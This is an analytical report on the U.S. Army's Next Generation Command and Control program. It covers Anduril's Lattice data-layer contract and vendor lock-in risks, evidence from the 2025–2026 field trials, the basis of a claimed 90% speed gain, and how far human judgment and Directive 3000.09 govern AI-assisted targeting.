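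In October 2026 the Army announced contracts with nine other suppliers for applications that will run on the common data layer. The contracts are worth a total of $93.6 million for one year, which is about $10.4 million per company on average and a little over half the value of Anduril's base period. Ceder lists the companies as AIR, Air Space Intelligence Federal, General Dynamics Mission Systems, Immersive Wisdom, LMI, Mente Systems, Onebrief, Rune Technologies and Stilman Advanced Strategies.

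At least two of the nine have their own long-term contracts with the government. Rune makes TyrOS, which forecasts the supplies a unit will need. It won a competition for a contract worth up to $99 million over five years, according to FedOps, a website that republishes federal contract notices. AIR, which makes software for tracking readiness, has a contract worth up to $200 million over five years, Edwards (2026) reported in *Air Books $200M DOW Contract for Army NGC2*.

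Rune and AIR have direct contracts with the government, which make them more independent of Anduril than subcontractors would be. A subcontractor would rely on Anduril for both income and access to the data. Rune and AIR still need Anduril's layer to reach the data, but Anduril can't end their contracts.

The U.S. Army says more than 60 companies contribute to NGC2, and it plans to keep adding and dropping suppliers. Axios counted just over 40 applications at PC-C6, so the 60 companies probably include makers of radios, servers and other equipment. Maj. Gen. Ellis expects the 4th Infantry Division to "onboard and offboard applications all the time" (Walker, 2026, *Army leaders discuss operationalizing NGC2*).

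Observers will learn more about the data layer when the Army removes applications than when it adds them, because any program can sign up new companies while it has money. If the Army dropped a popular application and a competitor's replacement was reading the same data a few weeks later, that would be good evidence that the layer works as Anduril claims.

### Why the shared layer is harder to replace

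Even if all 60 companies could connect to Lattice without trouble, the Army could still find Lattice very hard to remove. Each application maker writes software for the layer's formats, and soldiers build their routines around that software. Every new application makes the layer more useful and harder to replace, so attracting more suppliers will strengthen Anduril's position.

In January 2026, when two companies were still building rival data layers, Jesse Tolleson, a senior Army acquisition official, said NGC2 allows "competition at every layer" (Walker 2026, *Army leaders encourage industry to 'bring your core strength'*). Army officials had also told GAO that units might use different software for different situations, as long as all had the same data capabilities. Since June, the Army has had one common data layer with one company in charge, and the competition is mostly in the other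 three layers.

Anduril's public license for the Lattice software development kit, the tools outside programmers use to connect their products, leaves the company with considerable control by default. The April 2025 version lets developers keep the rights to their own applications, but they may use the kit only for products compatible with Anduril's technology, and Anduril alone decides what counts as compatible. The company can also change the kit without notice, in ways that may break existing applications, or stop providing it.

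Developers also may not use the kit to build applications for other platforms. If the Army moved to another company's data layer, developers could keep their applications but would have to rewrite the parts that connect to the data.

Much of the wording in these terms closely follows Google's license for Android developers, so they are less worrying than they sound. Google is not expected to consult every app developer before changing Android. But the Army has more at stake, because an update that breaks an application could stop an artillery mission. It needed better terms than these and may have negotiated them in its own contract with Anduril, which is not public.

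Anduril also competes with some of the companies that connect to its data layer. It sells Voyager, a rugged computer for vehicles, as well as drones and software that suggests courses of action to commanders. If a rival's planning application runs slowly, the rival may blame Lattice, and Anduril will be best placed to say whether that is true. Even if Anduril behaves well, its own products are likely to work well on the layer first, because its engineers will know it better than outsiders do.

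The enterprise contract also gives Anduril a less obvious advantage. The Army can now buy another Anduril product by placing an order, while buying from a company without such a contract takes longer. Rune has an enterprise contract too, but smaller or newer companies may not. *Smarter Acquisition* (Lynch, 2026) sets out the Army's argument that these contracts are like buying in bulk and that vendors still compete for its business.

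The only real case of the Army changing its data layer is the 25th Infantry Division's switch from Lockheed's software to Anduril's, which Anduril hoped to complete in about six months. This suggests that a single division can manage a change when it has used the old software for less than a year and the outgoing supplier is still under contract and helping.

Replacing the data layer across the whole Army would be much slower. The Army plans to equip two or three divisions a year, according to McMiler. If the replacement went at the same pace, 11 divisions would take roughly four to six years. New software alone should be quicker to install than a full stack with radios and servers, but for some years the Army would have to run two data layers and keep them exchanging data. The Army has long tolerated AFATDS, which suggests that it will accept many shortcomings before it replaces software.

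Other companies can still propose commercial technology for NGC2 through an Army invitation that covers all four layers and stays open for two years. Officials told GAO that having several vendors lets them revisit their choices. The Army had made awards under the invitation by August 2025, so it must close by August 2027 unless the Army extends it, while Anduril's contract could run until 2031.

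GAO's two recommendations in August 2026 concerned the program's schedule and total cost, both of which affect how easily the Army can change its plans. Without an estimate of NGC2's lifetime cost, the Army can't easily judge whether leaving a supplier would be worth the money.

### What a buyer should check

Even if the Army owns every position and fuel report in the system, that ownership is of limited use unless it also has the right to let other companies build software that handles the data in the same way. Under Pentagon purchasing rules, the government normally buys commercial software under the company's public license unless it negotiates other terms. Anduril's public license bars developers from using its development kit to build another one, so the Army needs explicit permission to share the interface specifications with Anduril's competitors and let them build products that use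 them.

Some of the necessary information is already available. Anduril's entity format is public. According to a notice on FedOps, the Army has shared its requirements for each layer and an outline of the architecture with companies that register on a military website. A competitor can therefore learn what the data layer has to do, but the contract determines whether it may copy how Lattice does it.

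Exporting the data is easier to test. The Army could export a week of a division's data, load it into another company's software, and see whether a staff could continue its work. The export would have to include the history, which the shared map doesn't keep, and a record of who changed what. It would fail the test if only Anduril's engineers could interpret the files, even if no data were missing.

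New applications need security approval from the Army and, under the public license, approval from Anduril that they are compatible with Lattice. The companies that lead the work in each division also help to bring in other suppliers. It would be better for the Army to decide compatibility too, against published criteria and with a deadline. A simple measure would be the number of days an application takes to get from submission to soldiers' screens, and any large gap between Anduril's products and those of its direct competitors would need an explanation.

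The cost of changing supplier is the hardest to estimate in advance, but a contract can limit it. The contract can require the supplier to keep old interfaces working for a set time after each update and, if it is replaced, to help its successor for a fixed period at an agreed price. The Army could also pay a second company every year to run a small data layer in one brigade, which would give the Army a working alternative when it negotiates Anduril's later contract options.

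The 25th Division's switch should already be producing figures on how many applications the companies had to rewrite, how many hours that took, and what data was lost. The Army could publish these figures and use them as a minimum estimate of what leaving Anduril would cost.

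## What the field trials showed

Between September 2025 and July 2026 the Army tested NGC2 in 11 exercises. The 4th Infantry Division used Anduril's version in five exercises called Ivy Sting, a larger one called Ivy Mass, and finally PC-C6. The 25th Infantry Division used Lockheed Martin's data layer in four exercises called Lightning Surge. The exercises became much larger and harder, and soldiers found uses for the system, but the Army has published very few measurements from them.

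### What makes a trial convincing

An exercise can go well for reasons that have little to do with the equipment. Four conditions make this less likely.

A trial should include a free-playing opponent, meaning a force that chooses its own moves and tries to win. In a scripted exercise, the staff know roughly where the target will appear and can prepare for it. Soldiers should also run the system without company engineers beside them, because an engineer who quietly restarts a server hides a fault that a unit on a Pacific island would have to fix for itself. Neither the supplier nor the division that developed the prototype should take the measurements. The Army should publish in advance what would count as failure, since otherwise it can call almost any result a success.

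| Trial | Date | Free-playing opponent | No company engineers | Independent measurement | Published criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivy Sting 1 | September 2025 | No | No | Partly | No |
| Ivy Sting 2 | November 2025 | No | No | Partly | No |
| Ivy Sting 3 | December 2025 | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Lightning Surge 1 | January 2026 | No | No | Partly | No |
| Ivy Sting 4 | January–February 2026 | No | No | Partly | No |
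| Lightning Surge 2 | February 2026 | No | No | Partly | No |
| Ivy Sting 5 | March 2026 | No | No | Partly | No |
| Ivy Mass | April–May 2026 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Lightning Surge 3 | May 2026 | No | No | Partly | No |
| Lightning Surge 4 | June 2026 | No | No | Partly | No |
| PC-C6 | July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |

These scores are judgments based on published accounts, and "no" includes cases where the accounts don't mention the condition. Every trial gets "partly" for measurement because the Army Test and Evaluation Command, which is separate from the program office, followed both divisions for nearly a year. According to DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026), the command's evaluators compared soldiers' comments with the systems' digital logs. They shared their findings with leaders and developers after each experiment, but the findings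 aren't public.

Engineers who are connecting the parts for the first time learn more from a simple test they can repeat than from a chaotic battle, so a low score isn't a criticism of an early trial. But a low score limits how much anyone can conclude from the trial about whether the system is ready for other units.

### Ivy Sting

The series began at Fort Carson, Colorado, with one howitzer and one observer on a hill. The division commander, Maj. Gen. Ellis, started with artillery because everyone understood the steps and his staff could attach other tasks to them later. Breaking Defense's *In NGC2 first, Army uses beta artillery data tool in howitzer strike* (2025) describes the old method, in which a target passes through four staff groups before the gun crew gets it. Soldiers fired at one target using AFATDS, the old artillery system, and at another using its successor, the Artillery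 Execution Suite (AXS).

In a rehearsal a few days earlier, soldiers had spent more than two hours troubleshooting AFATDS because of a problem with how it counts days. AXS was ready that same day before the crew had finished digging in the howitzer. This is good evidence that AXS is easier to start, but it compares the two systems on a day when AFATDS was broken. A company account on Soldier Systems Daily said the new process delivered fire "faster, more reliably, and more resiliently" than older systems, but one target per system is far too few to show that either is more reliable.

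Officials said they were validating the system at Ivy Sting 1 rather than stress-testing it. "There's not one criteria that says a success or failure," Ellis told reporters. He already considered the exercise a success because the crew had fired live rounds two days earlier than planned.

For Ivy Sting 2, the division used three guns, a drone and six command posts. It ran four "threads", each following one task, such as a resupply, from beginning to end. The command posts were still next to each other in a training complex. The division controlled the range and the airspace above it, so it didn't have to negotiate with other aircraft. The team had also spent a week training image-recognition software on the old vehicles it would shoot at.

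When a reporter asked how much faster the software made the process, Ellis said it was faster but "I don't know that I've got the measurable", according to the transcript in the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025). Joseph Welch, the Army's lead official for NGC2, said the gain was hard to measure because it depended on the target and the conditions. Their answers are a reason for caution about the more exact figures that came later.

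The clearest failure of the series came at Ivy Sting 3. In November, Lt. Col. Dana Lafarier, an artillery battalion commander, had said that a software release due at the end of that month would let crews fire every type of mission they needed to qualify. In December the division attempted Table XII, one of the more advanced of the Army's numbered artillery tests. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the guns fired and the simpler orders worked, but AXS could not calculate several of the more specific missions. One soldier called the result an "admin shoot", meaning an exercise that satisfies a paperwork requirement without giving the crews realistic training.

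Ellis said that the attempt had been "massively aspirational" and that the program was ahead of schedule because the missing code wasn't due until January. That is hard to reconcile with the forecast Lafarier made a month earlier. The division met 11 of its 13 critical objectives, but the newspaper doesn't list them, so it's unclear how serious the two misses were.

The problem was in AXS, an application, so it is weak evidence about Lattice. But it shows that a unit can have a working data layer and still be unable to fire. AXS started as software for rocket missions, and its developers were adding cannons and new types of ammunition while the division tested it. It also relied on detailed weather data from a system more than 15 years old, which the team found difficult to connect securely.

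Ellis pointed out a less technical obstacle during the same exercise. The whole unit's supply status was written on a piece of cardboard from a ration pack, tucked behind a radio in a first sergeant's vehicle, so Lattice couldn't share it until somebody typed it in.

The last two Ivy Stings were much larger. At Ivy Sting 4, Anduril counted more than 50 "use cases" in structured training lanes, including exchanges of data between the Army and the Marine Corps. At Ivy Sting 5, the Army counted 35 mission threads. In November, Ellis had expected 12 or 13 by then. The program may have grown faster than he expected, or the Army may have begun counting smaller tasks separately. Anduril and the Army used different units, so their totals don't show that the fifth exercise was smaller than the fourth.

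Ivy Sting 5 included the test in which the Army cut a unit's link to higher headquarters. In another scenario, a special operations unit found a target and passed it digitally to the Army, where software suggested responses. A commander chose one, and a Marine rocket crew received the target without anyone retyping the data. Anduril says this cut the process "from hours to minutes", but doesn't give the times or the number of attempts. An ordinary Army mission would probably gain less, because the data in this scenario crossed between services and classification levels, where copying by hand is especially slow.

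### Ivy Mass

In this final rehearsal for PC-C6, the division fought a live opposing force while a separate team carried out simulated cyber and electronic attacks. The exercise was much larger than Ivy Sting 5, held about two months earlier.

| Connected to the system | Ivy Sting 5 | Ivy Mass |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers' tablets and other devices | About 10 | More than 2,500 |
| Field computers running Lattice | About 65 | More than 130 |
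| Applications | More than 20 | 40 |
| Data feeds | More than 25 | 36 |
| Sensors and weapons | More than 25 | 37 |

The Ivy Mass figures come from Anduril's account in MilitaryLeak's *How Team Anduril and US Army Took Lattice Across the 4th Infantry* (2026). They are good evidence that the data layer can connect many more devices than it did in March, but they don't show how many of the 2,500 devices worked at once, how long data took to reach them, or how often soldiers lost their connection.

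Anduril also says the entire division was on the mesh. But *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* (Bailey and Walker, 2026), an official Army account, says the full stack covered two brigades and support elements. A further brigade supported the exercise. Ellis later said that deployments to the southern border and the Middle East had taken many of his brigades away during the prototype work. "Division scale" therefore means a division headquarters and a large part of its force.

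The best result from Ivy Mass was that soldiers set up new field computers, updated software and connected new equipment, all of which Anduril's staff had led in earlier exercises. They also wrote eight small additions to Lattice. One soldier used AI coding tools to make Circle-X, a vehicle maintenance application that exchanges data with the Army's main logistics system. According to Anduril, most of the soldiers' feedback was about making the software easier to use rather than adding features.

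It is less clear how far the soldiers managed without help. The Washington Times (2026) reported before the exercise that they would run the system largely without contractors beside them. But Defense Daily's *Anduril Details Scaling Up NGC2 Work At Division-Level Ivy Mass Exercise* (2026) includes an Army photograph of an industry partner working with soldiers at Fort Carson on 8 May, during a rehearsal for operating with degraded communications. Bailey and Walker also quote an officer who praised working "side-by-side" with the companies. Having engineers at a rehearsal is sensible, but it makes Ivy Mass only a partial test of whether soldiers can fix problems alone.

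The Army came closer to publishing criteria for Ivy Mass than for most of the other trials. It wanted to shorten the average time from a sensor's report to a decision, reduce the mental load on soldiers, and keep essential systems available more of the time. It gave no targets for these, and Bailey and Walker don't say in their June article how much any of them improved.

### Lightning Surge

The 25th Division's exercises are the main evidence of how NGC2 works across the Pacific, but they all used the Lockheed data layer that the Army has since decided to replace.

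Lockheed delivered its first version at Lightning Surge 1 in Hawaii in January 2026. A month later, Lightning Surge 2 focused on sending artillery missions digitally from an observer to the guns. Observers entered targets on handheld devices, and the data layer passed them to AXS, which calculated the firing data. *Accelerating transformative technologies aids commanders’ readiness across the Pacific* (Bailey, 2026) reports that private 5G, a local mobile network that the unit runs itself, carried the missions from the fire direction officer to the guns. The Army had never used 5G as the main route for this, and the division kept satellite radios as a backup.

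The division demonstrated a complete digital path in a week-long exercise, and live howitzer fire confirmed that the last step worked. The published accounts don't include the number of missions the crews attempted or the number that failed.

Lightning Surge 3, in May 2026, covered the greatest distance, linking Hawaii, the US mainland and the Philippines. The division ran it during Balikatan, an annual exercise with the Philippine armed forces, alongside a live-fire beach defense on 4 May.

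*Balikatan 2026* (Estrada, 2026) describes a beach defense that followed a fixed order. Aircraft struck targets far out at sea, rocket artillery followed, helicopters attacked as the simulated enemy approached the shore, and infantry in the dunes fired last. Planners had agreed safe target areas with local officials to protect fishing grounds. The staff knew what was coming and in which order, and the system never had to cope with an enemy who did something unexpected. The event had to be scripted because it used live fire near a town and an airport.

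The day was also a visitors' day. Col. Daniel VonBenken, who commands the division's artillery, said the event "isn't about testing experimental gear" but about refining a fielded capability (Estrada, 2026, *US Army, Philippine allies test advanced warfare capabilities at Balikatan 2026*). But the Army was still calling the system a prototype at the time. Either way, Lightning Surge 3 is better treated as a demonstration that the three sites could share data than as a test of how reliably they could do so.

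In June, for Lightning Surge 4, the division worked from Hawaii and the Philippines and turned to supply, trying to predict what units would need before they asked. Lockheed Martin's *Surging Ahead with Speed to Meet Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2)* says its team's work there showed how AI and shared data could cut the time needed to strike a target "from minutes to seconds". An officer in the 4th Division had used nearly the same phrase about Anduril's version in December. If both are right, much of the gain probably comes from eliminating manual steps, which either company's data layer can do.

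I Corps will use Anduril's data layer over these distances, and Lockheed's results can't show how well that layer will work. Ellis's division was due to fly its own version to Indonesia in late August 2026 for the Garuda Shield exercise, which should have provided the first relevant evidence.

### Project Convergence-Capstone 6

PC-C6 came closest to testing NGC2 in realistic conditions. For ten days in July 2026, the 4th Division fought the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, which plays the enemy at Fort Irwin and knows the ground well. Ellis put the number of participants at about 8,900, while *Project Convergence-Capstone 6* (Borgeson, 2026) gives more than 9,700. The participants included a multinational brigade with Canadian, Australian, British and New Zealand soldiers.

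Col. Shaun Conlin, who helped direct the exercise, told Borgeson that earlier experiments had been "strictly controlled". This time the Army allowed more free play because controlled experiments hadn't shown whether NGC2 could withstand the strain of combat. Company staff also had to stay out of the training area, so soldiers fought without their help.

The Army put more traffic on the network than the soldiers alone could have generated. A simulation team sent messages from imaginary neighboring divisions and a corps, and could raise or lower the volume, according to *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026). More than 100 assessors recorded the results. The simulation team was still working on simulating complex patterns of degraded communications and hoped to have a better model for the next experiment. The opposing force used real jammers,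 but PC-C6 did not fully test the broken and intermittent links that I Corps should expect.

Ellis said the shared picture of where soldiers and the enemy were "really worked" and let the division move and fire faster, Axios reported. Soldiers in small units agreed that the live location tracking was useful and liked some of the AI applications. Journalists heard this directly from dozens of people at Fort Irwin, so it is more convincing than a company's account.

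They also heard about many failures. Equipment overheated in the desert, and soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Connections dropped fairly often. Some applications didn't show all the data soldiers needed, according to DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026). Some soldiers also lost access for a time, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup.

Soldiers in the trials had earlier complained about repeatedly typing long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Axios reports that commanders got the suppliers to redesign the process so that soldiers logged in once.

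Scouts and infantry were testing several new drone models. The soldiers DefenseScoop interviewed said either that their drones weren't connected to NGC2 or that they didn't know. Anduril told the publication that its own attack drone, the Bolt-M, was connected. Both accounts could be true if the connection existed but gave the soldiers no visible benefit.

Without a connection, a drone's operator has to report a target by radio or type it into a tablet, one of the slow steps NGC2 is supposed to remove. The Army had said that the ability to work with NGC2 was a key consideration when it chose technology for PC-C6, so the missing connections must have mattered.

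The drones were still useful without NGC2. One platoon leader, who had only one armored vehicle left, used a drone to destroy passing enemy vehicles without revealing his position. His success shouldn't count as evidence for NGC2's data layer.

The overheating was a problem with radios, antennas and computers, while Anduril's new contract initially focuses on data software. The dropped connections probably began in the radios too. The incomplete applications are more worrying for the contract. The data may never have entered the shared layer, or the application may have failed to display data that was there. It isn't clear from the published accounts which happened.

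Keeping the companies' engineers away made the trial more realistic but made faults harder to diagnose. A spokesman for Teledyne FLIR, which makes one of the drones, said that its staff couldn't tell straight away whether a problem was a malfunction or "operator error", and that they had been given very little time to train the soldiers. The Army's evaluators should be able to answer some of these questions from the digital logs.

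Ellis later told the conference covered in AFCEA's *The U.S. Army’s Next Generation Command and Control Is ‘Ready,’ Leader Says* that processing a target took under four minutes and that a leader at the exercise saw a 60% increase in the volume of fire. It is unclear who this leader was. AFCEA presents the leader as someone in a command post using NGC2, but Ellis spoke of the fire "he had coming at him", which sounds like the opposing commander. The baseline for the 60% is also unclear. If it is an earlier exercise at Fort Irwin, the 4th Division might have had more guns or more targets than the earlier unit.

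### The 90% claim

After the contract award, McMiler (2026) reported in *Army Taps Anduril for Up to $1.8B NGC2 Data Layer Rollout* that, according to Anduril, NGC2 cut the time required for artillery fires by 90% compared with legacy systems during Ivy Mass.

Anduril is the only source named for the 90% figure. The baseline is just "legacy systems", which could mean AFATDS alone or the whole chain of four staff groups and their separate computers. McMiler doesn't say how many missions were timed or who timed them. Anduril's May account of Ivy Mass gives many other numbers but not the 90%, and the Army's June account doesn't include it either.

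It also matters when the clock starts. In an invented example, the old method takes 50 minutes from when a drone first sees a rocket launcher to when a shell lands on it. The intelligence staff take 15 minutes to identify the launcher. The artillery and airspace staffs then take 30 minutes to prepare the mission, including 2 minutes to calculate the data for the shot. Aiming, loading and the shell's flight take the last 5 minutes. A company could honestly report a 90% cut in any of three cases.

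| What the clock covers | Old time | New time | Whole mission now takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating the data for the shot | 2 minutes | 12 seconds | About 48 minutes |
| All the artillery and airspace staff work | 30 minutes | 3 minutes | 23 minutes |
| From first sighting to impact | 50 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |

If the launcher drives away after 20 minutes, it escapes in the first two cases. The 90% cut makes the difference between hitting and missing it only in the third case. That case is also the hardest to believe, because software can't make a shell fly faster or a crew load much more quickly, and loading and flight would use up most of the five minutes.

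Starting the clock even earlier would also make the new system look better. If the old time included two hours of troubleshooting, like the delay before Ivy Sting 1, the old mission would take 170 minutes. A new system could then take 17 minutes and still achieve a 90% cut.

The Army's figures for the old method vary too. Officers told The Washington Times in 2025 that clearing a strike could take up to 20 minutes, while Ballew's article for the Army says clearing the airspace alone took more than 45. Ellis's four minutes per target would be 80% shorter than the first figure and 91% shorter than the second. These figures measure different steps, so neither percentage is a real result, but they show how much the calculated improvement depends on the baseline.

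Failed missions can also distort the average. At Ivy Sting 3, AXS couldn't calculate some missions. An average of only the missions AXS completed would leave out the ones in which soldiers had to fall back on another method, and those are probably the slowest.

The 90% figure is plausible for the staff work in the middle of a mission, where NGC2 removes retyping and radio calls, but there is no good public evidence that it applies to the whole mission. Anduril or the Army could settle the question by publishing when the timing started and stopped, how many missions were attempted and how many failed, and the typical time with each system under the same conditions.

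### "Ready to scale" and "functional but not optimized"

In the U.S. Army statement declaring NGC2 ready to scale, Ellis called it "functional but not optimized" and said his division would spend the next year refining how it fights with the system.

The two descriptions are compatible if the Army means to expand only the parts that worked. Gen. LaNeve, the vice chief of staff, told reporters that the Army would "walk away" from equipment that didn't perform as advertised. Welch said it was easier to provide data software and applications to higher headquarters than to provide radios and small computers to units near the front. By that reasoning, it makes sense to begin with the data layer at I Corps headquarters, where overheated antennas are likely to be less common, but a brigade in the field still needs the parts that caused the most trouble.

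The timing is harder to defend. The Army declared NGC2 ready on the day the exercise ended, before its independent evaluators had finished their analysis. Nearly two weeks later, the Army Test and Evaluation Command told DefenseScoop that it was still working on the NGC2 results and had nothing to share. Leaders had findings from earlier trials and could observe PC-C6 themselves, but they can't have based the announcement on a finished evaluation of the only trial that combined a free-playing opponent with soldiers working without company engineers.

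## What the AI does and where a person decides

In the trials, NGC2 probably saved time mostly by ending retyping and radio relays, which doesn't require AI. So far, the AI has mainly picked out objects in drone video for a soldier to look at. Army officials and suppliers also talk about AI that drafts plans, forecasts supplies and manages the network, but soldiers have used these functions much less, or not at all.

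### What soldiers have used so far

| Function | Evidence of use | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing vehicles in drone video | Used from November 2025 | Checked the target and decided whether to fire |
| Shortening work on the list of priority targets | Used by the 4th Division by March 2026 | Made the decisions |
| Suggesting responses to a target | Used in one scenario at Ivy Sting 5 | A commander chose a response |
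| Drafting and comparing plans | Available at Ivy Mass, with no published results | Not described |
| Predicting supply needs | In development in January 2026, tried in June | Not described |
| Choosing network paths | Only requested, as of February 2026 | Switched paths by hand |
| Analyzing electronic warfare data | Only planned, as of April 2026 | Analyzed the data themselves |

Image recognition first appeared in NGC2 at Ivy Sting 2, according to Breaking Defense's *'That's a tank'* (2025). A Ghost-X drone streamed video, and software detected objects in it and assessed the damage after a strike. ASDNews' *How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2* (2025) reports that soldiers helped train the models on a Striveworks platform.

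This was an easy test. According to the U.S. Army transcript, Maj. Gen. Ellis told reporters that the software was looking for one target and that soldiers "kind of know where that target is". Finding an old vehicle on a firing range doesn't show that the software can tell an enemy rocket launcher from a fuel truck or a decoy. Ellis said telling several targets apart would come later. The published accounts of later exercises don't include an error rate.

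The models also needed a good connection, because drone video had to reach the cloud before they could process it. In *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025), Col. Chris Anderson, who manages the Army's data and AI work for command systems, said computing power was almost unlimited at the strategic level but "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story". A brigade that lost its connection might have to go back to having soldiers watch the video.

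There is less evidence about planning software. MilitaryLeak lists generating courses of action among the functions that applications added at Ivy Mass. Onebrief's *Compressing Army Planning Timelines from Hours to Minutes* (2026) claims large time savings in its title, but Onebrief sells the planning software. An officer can check a photograph of a tank in seconds, but a plan is harder to check because he needs to know which alternatives the software left out.

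In February 2026, the 25th Infantry Division's version of the system could not select network paths automatically. Lt. Col. Adam Brinkman, the division's communications chief, said each manual switch between paths had taken "a significant engineering effort", according to Defense One's *25th ID helping the Army smooth out the wrinkles* (2026). He wanted the system to identify the best route and switch to it automatically. A wrong choice of route could delay a fire mission, but this function would not select targets.

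### A fire mission in Hawaii

The 25th Division's digital fire missions at Lightning Surge 2, in February 2026, show most clearly how the work divides between people and machines. The missions ran on Lockheed's data layer, so I Corps will use different software, but the division of work should be much the same. The table combines accounts from Bailey, the U.S. Army and Estrada's *In the Pacific, 25th ID Soldiers lead Army's push* (2026).

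| Step | Who or what does it | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the target | Forward observer | A person decides |
| Send its details | Observer, with a handheld device | A person starts it and the network does the rest |
| Put it on the shared map | Data layer | Automated |
| Decide if, when and how to attack | Fire direction officer and commanders | Software informs and a person decides |
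| Approve the mission | Leaders at the command post | A person approves |
| Calculate the data for the shot | Artillery Execution Suite (AXS) | Automated |
| Send the mission to the gun | Private 5G, with satellite radio as a backup | Automated |
| Load, aim and fire | Howitzer crew | People act |

In these accounts, a trained observer identified the target without a recommendation from software, so the leaders who approved the mission were checking a colleague's report. Estrada writes that they "quickly verified and approved the mission with a few clicks", but does not say whether they looked at an image, the coordinates or just a symbol on the map.

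The 4th Division gave software a larger role. According to Heininger, its models nominated targets from sensor data, and the commander reviewed the information and decided whether to order a fire mission. If the Army combines this with the 25th Division's workflow, software will do part of the observer's job. The officer at the command post may then be the only person who judges whether the target is real, which would make a few clicks a much weaker safeguard than they were in Hawaii.

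The order of the steps could matter too. Bailey reports that target data entered the data platform and AXS at the same time, but the published accounts don't make clear whether AXS waits for approval before it calculates the shot. If AXS has already calculated the shot when an officer opens the request, only his approval remains, and stopping the mission takes more effort than letting it continue.

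In November 2025, a reporter asked Ellis whether people always had eyes on the target before the decision to fire. He said yes, but added that "today we're still early on" and that AI would help decide which video feeds deserved attention as their number grew. People could then still look at every target before firing, but they would see only what the software passed on to them.

### The four-minute goal

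Maj. Gen. James Bartholomees, who commands the 25th Division, told Defense One that he wanted a round to land less than four minutes after an enemy was detected electronically. He was describing a single target whose identity and location were unknown at the start, and he called this "a very achievable goal". Ellis later gave a figure of under four minutes at PC-C6, but that was for processing a target and may not include the shell's flight.

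Suppose aiming and loading take one minute and the shell flies for another. The staff then have two minutes to locate the enemy, identify it, clear the airspace, choose a gun and approve the shot. An electronic detection shows that something is transmitting, but not what it looks like. Unless a drone is already nearby, the officer must either approve a target he hasn't seen or miss the goal. If one officer had to handle ten simultaneous detections in those two minutes, he would have 12 seconds for each.

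The 25th Division has already had trouble with the volume of data. Brinkman said thousands of data objects came from Palantir's software, and soldiers could take all of them or none. Lockheed and Palantir built an application that let soldiers select what they needed. A filter like this makes an officer's job manageable, but a bad setting could hide a record that would have led the officer to reject a target.

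### What the Pentagon's rule covers

The Pentagon's rule on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every shot. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that human judgment can mean broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A Pentagon statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cites the directive for the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop", which may be the Pentagon's practice but is more than the directive requires.

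The directive probably doesn't cover most of NGC2's targeting software. It applies only to weapon systems, including semi-autonomous ones in which software finds and ranks possible targets and an operator selects which to attack. It excludes unguided munitions, such as ordinary howitzer shells. It would therefore cover a recognition model built into a guided missile, but probably not the same model running on a command-post computer and recommending a target to an officer who then orders howitzer fire.

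Whether the directive covers NGC2 is arguable, because the Pentagon generally defines a weapon system to include its related equipment. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole AI-supported chain from detection to strike as a weapon system, which would clearly bring NGC2 under the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tightening the existing definitions instead. CSIS's proposal fits NGC2 better, because mistakes in choosing a target can happen long before anyone fires a weapon.

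The rule may also be changing. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Before then, Senator Ruben Gallego warned the defense secretary in a letter that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian harm, and asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to use their judgment (Gallego, 2026). On 16 September, Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, still cited the 2023 version as the rule in force.

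Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* requires that Congress be notified of waivers under the directive. But if NGC2's software falls outside the directive, the Army doesn't need a waiver, so Congress wouldn't be notified.

The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" could fill part of this gap, but an October 2026 GAO report found that military AI projects did not always follow them closely, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). GAO's survey included target-recognition projects. The finding covers Pentagon projects in general, so it is a reason to ask the Army about NGC2 rather than evidence that NGC2 breaks the guidelines.

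### Speed and judgment

Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said at the end of PC-C6 that the side that senses a target, processes the data and strikes fastest wins, according to the U.S. Army. Brig. Gen. Shane Taylor, who oversees the Army's command and network programs, told Bailey that AI would remain a decision aid and commanders would make the final decisions.

Speed also protects soldiers. An enemy can trace a shell back to the gun that fired it, and Sgt. Maj. Alexander told Estrada that faster missions let his crews shoot and move before anyone fires back. Speed doesn't have to weaken judgment, either. If software saves ten minutes of retyping, an officer could use one of them to look more carefully at the target. The disagreement is about what the Army will do with the time it saves, and a commander under attack will be tempted to use all of it to fire at more targets.

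At a congressional human rights hearing in September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Oliverio reported. She doubted that a person supervising several AI systems could spot a bad recommendation in time. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, added that small changes in such a system's inputs can produce very different results, and that it can be hard to reconstruct why it made a recommendation. The witnesses were describing military AI in general and did not present measurements from NGC2.

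Experiments on automated advice support their concern. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually right. These participants missed events that the aid failed to point out, and sometimes followed its advice when reliable instruments contradicted it. People without the aid did better at monitoring. The size of the effect may differ for trained artillery officers outside a laboratory, but the Army should expect both kinds of mistake.

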